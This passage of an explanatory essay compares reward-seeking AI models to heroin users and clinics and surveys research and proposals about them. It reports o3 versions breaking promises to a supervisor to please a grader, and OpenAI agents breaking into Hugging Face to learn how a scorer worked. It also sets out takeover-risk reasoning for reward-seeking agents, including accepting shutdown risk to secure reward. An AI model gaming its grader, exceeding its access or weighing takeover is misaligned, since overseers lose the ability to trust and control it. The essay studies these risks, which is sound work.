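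Byrnes also quotes a scheme from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) for making an AI short-sighted about its reward. The AI receives secret codes that it values for their own sake. The first gives it 99 per cent of the satisfaction it can ever have, the second 99 per cent of what remains, and so on. Each code is worth a hundredth of the one before, as if γ were 0.01. Such an AI would have little reason to risk the next code to secure all the later ones. Bostrom saw that it might still rebel if it doubted that the operator would hand over the codes. Byrnes adds that nobody currently knows how to give an AI such an exact goal.

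### Models that pursue their scores

Researchers have begun to look for planned reward-seeking in language models. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They asked whether the models were trying to do what their developers wanted or whatever the grader, the automated process that scores their answers, would reward. The two usually coincide, so the researchers had to separate them.

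They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other implied the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task. A version from late in training broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if its documents implied that the grader rewarded completion, and 9 per cent if they implied that it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

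This resembles the devaluation tests on rats, because the documents changed what the model expected an action to earn without rewarding the action. A pure habit of breaking promises would have continued regardless of the expected reward. The difference between 87 and 9 per cent is therefore good evidence that the late version chose its action partly for the result it expected.

Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat had a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues found that the trained version shifted its behaviour towards the grader's supposed preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

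These results are weaker evidence about how released products behave, because safety training may change that behavior. The rise during o3's training also varied from one test to another. Following a grader's preferences is much less drastic than taking control of the grader, although Højmark and colleagues think an extreme reward-seeker might try to do so.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers, and that some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. An agent pursuing only its own score would have little reason to take that risk unless it already expected to fail. The incident shows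 that agents planned ways around a scorer, but it doesn't show what they would do with a secure supply of reward.

Researchers also cannot yet tell whether such models pursue a high score for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to their goals. One obstacle is that almost any test of the question leads the models to reason about what the testers want to see, as *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes.

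The time horizon is just as uncertain. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes a model that wants a high reward on its current task from one that wants its developers to keep using it. The first resembles the short-sighted agent in the table, since its interest in the reward ends with the task, while the second has a reason to plan beyond it.

### What a guaranteed supply would do

If reward-seeking models resemble heroin users, engineers might treat them as clinics treat patients. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner suggest offering an AI a less harmful substitute for its goal, as methadone is for heroin, though they doubt that every AI would accept one. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes something closer to prescribed heroin. Developers would give a reward-seeking model nearly the full reward on every task, regardless of how well it did,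 unless they caught it undermining their control. They could add a small bonus for good work.

The essay compares this to hunger. Most people would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat, and feeding them removes their reason to do so. Heroin patients seem to calm down partly because a dose satisfies them for some hours, other wants return, and they trust the clinic to open the next day.

A reward-maximising agent would not become satiated by default. A patient who has had a full dose has little use for more that afternoon, but an agent that adds up its rewards still benefits from later ones, however much it has already received. If engineers capped the reward at 1 and always gave the agent that maximum, it could not gain by seeking a larger reward, but it would still gain by making its future rewards more secure. Engineers might build in something like satiation, as Bostrom's codes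 do. Tomasik notes that animals get bored and value each extra reward less, which stops them from exploiting one source until they collapse.

An agent might also become harder to satisfy. Developers might use further training to keep a satisfied model working hard, but Redwood Research warns that this could cause "hedonic adaptation", roughly like drug tolerance, so that easily provided rewards no longer satisfied the model. Without such training, the model might try less hard, as some patients with a secure supply spend their free afternoons on the couch. Because software need not go through withdrawal, an interrupted supply would lower the agent's total reward without making it desperate.

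Whether other motives would return depends on which ones the model had learned in training. A model that mainly wanted to help, but had also learned to chase scores, might go back to helping once its score was certain. Redwood Research hopes for this, especially on research that people cannot easily check. If a tenth of the model's motives were ambitions to take power, guaranteeing its score would leave those ambitions to direct its behavior, although it could still lose its reward if developers caught it. In an agent with no other motives, such as the one in Byrnes's plan, none could return.

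Clinics face a milder version of this problem. Some patients still sold drugs or broke other laws after they began receiving free heroin, but none gained the means to take over the clinic.

Trust may be the hardest to reproduce. Redwood Research's rule is that a fully satisfied AI should not attempt a takeover unless its chance of success exceeds its confidence that developers will keep rewarding it, multiplied by a threshold (0.99 in the essay's example). If that confidence falls from 90 per cent to 50 per cent, the required chance of success falls from about 89 per cent to about 50 per cent. The rule suits a model that cares about one task at a time. A far-sighted agent would also ask how long the rewards would last, as Martin did at the Norwegian clinic.

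The agent in the first row of the table already gets the maximum reward at every step, but it has a 0.001 chance per step of losing it. It would accept a 50 per cent risk of immediate shutdown to make its supply permanent. Since the reward can't be raised, only a longer and more believable guarantee of supply would lower the risk the agent is willing to take.

Engineers can build trust by keeping promises, including those they make during tests. Redwood Research's essay describes a small test of this, which offered Claude Opus 4.6 a choice between a guaranteed charitable donation and a gamble on whatever cheap thing it most wanted. In two trials the model denied having hidden wants, though in one it reluctantly chose the donation, and the author paid the money.

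A patient can also check a clinic's promises in ways that an AI may not be able to check its developers' promises. He remembers getting his dose yesterday, and he can ask other patients whether the clinic has ever turned them away. Developers can alter what an AI believes, as Højmark and colleagues did with their invented documents, so an AI would have reason to doubt even its own record of past rewards.
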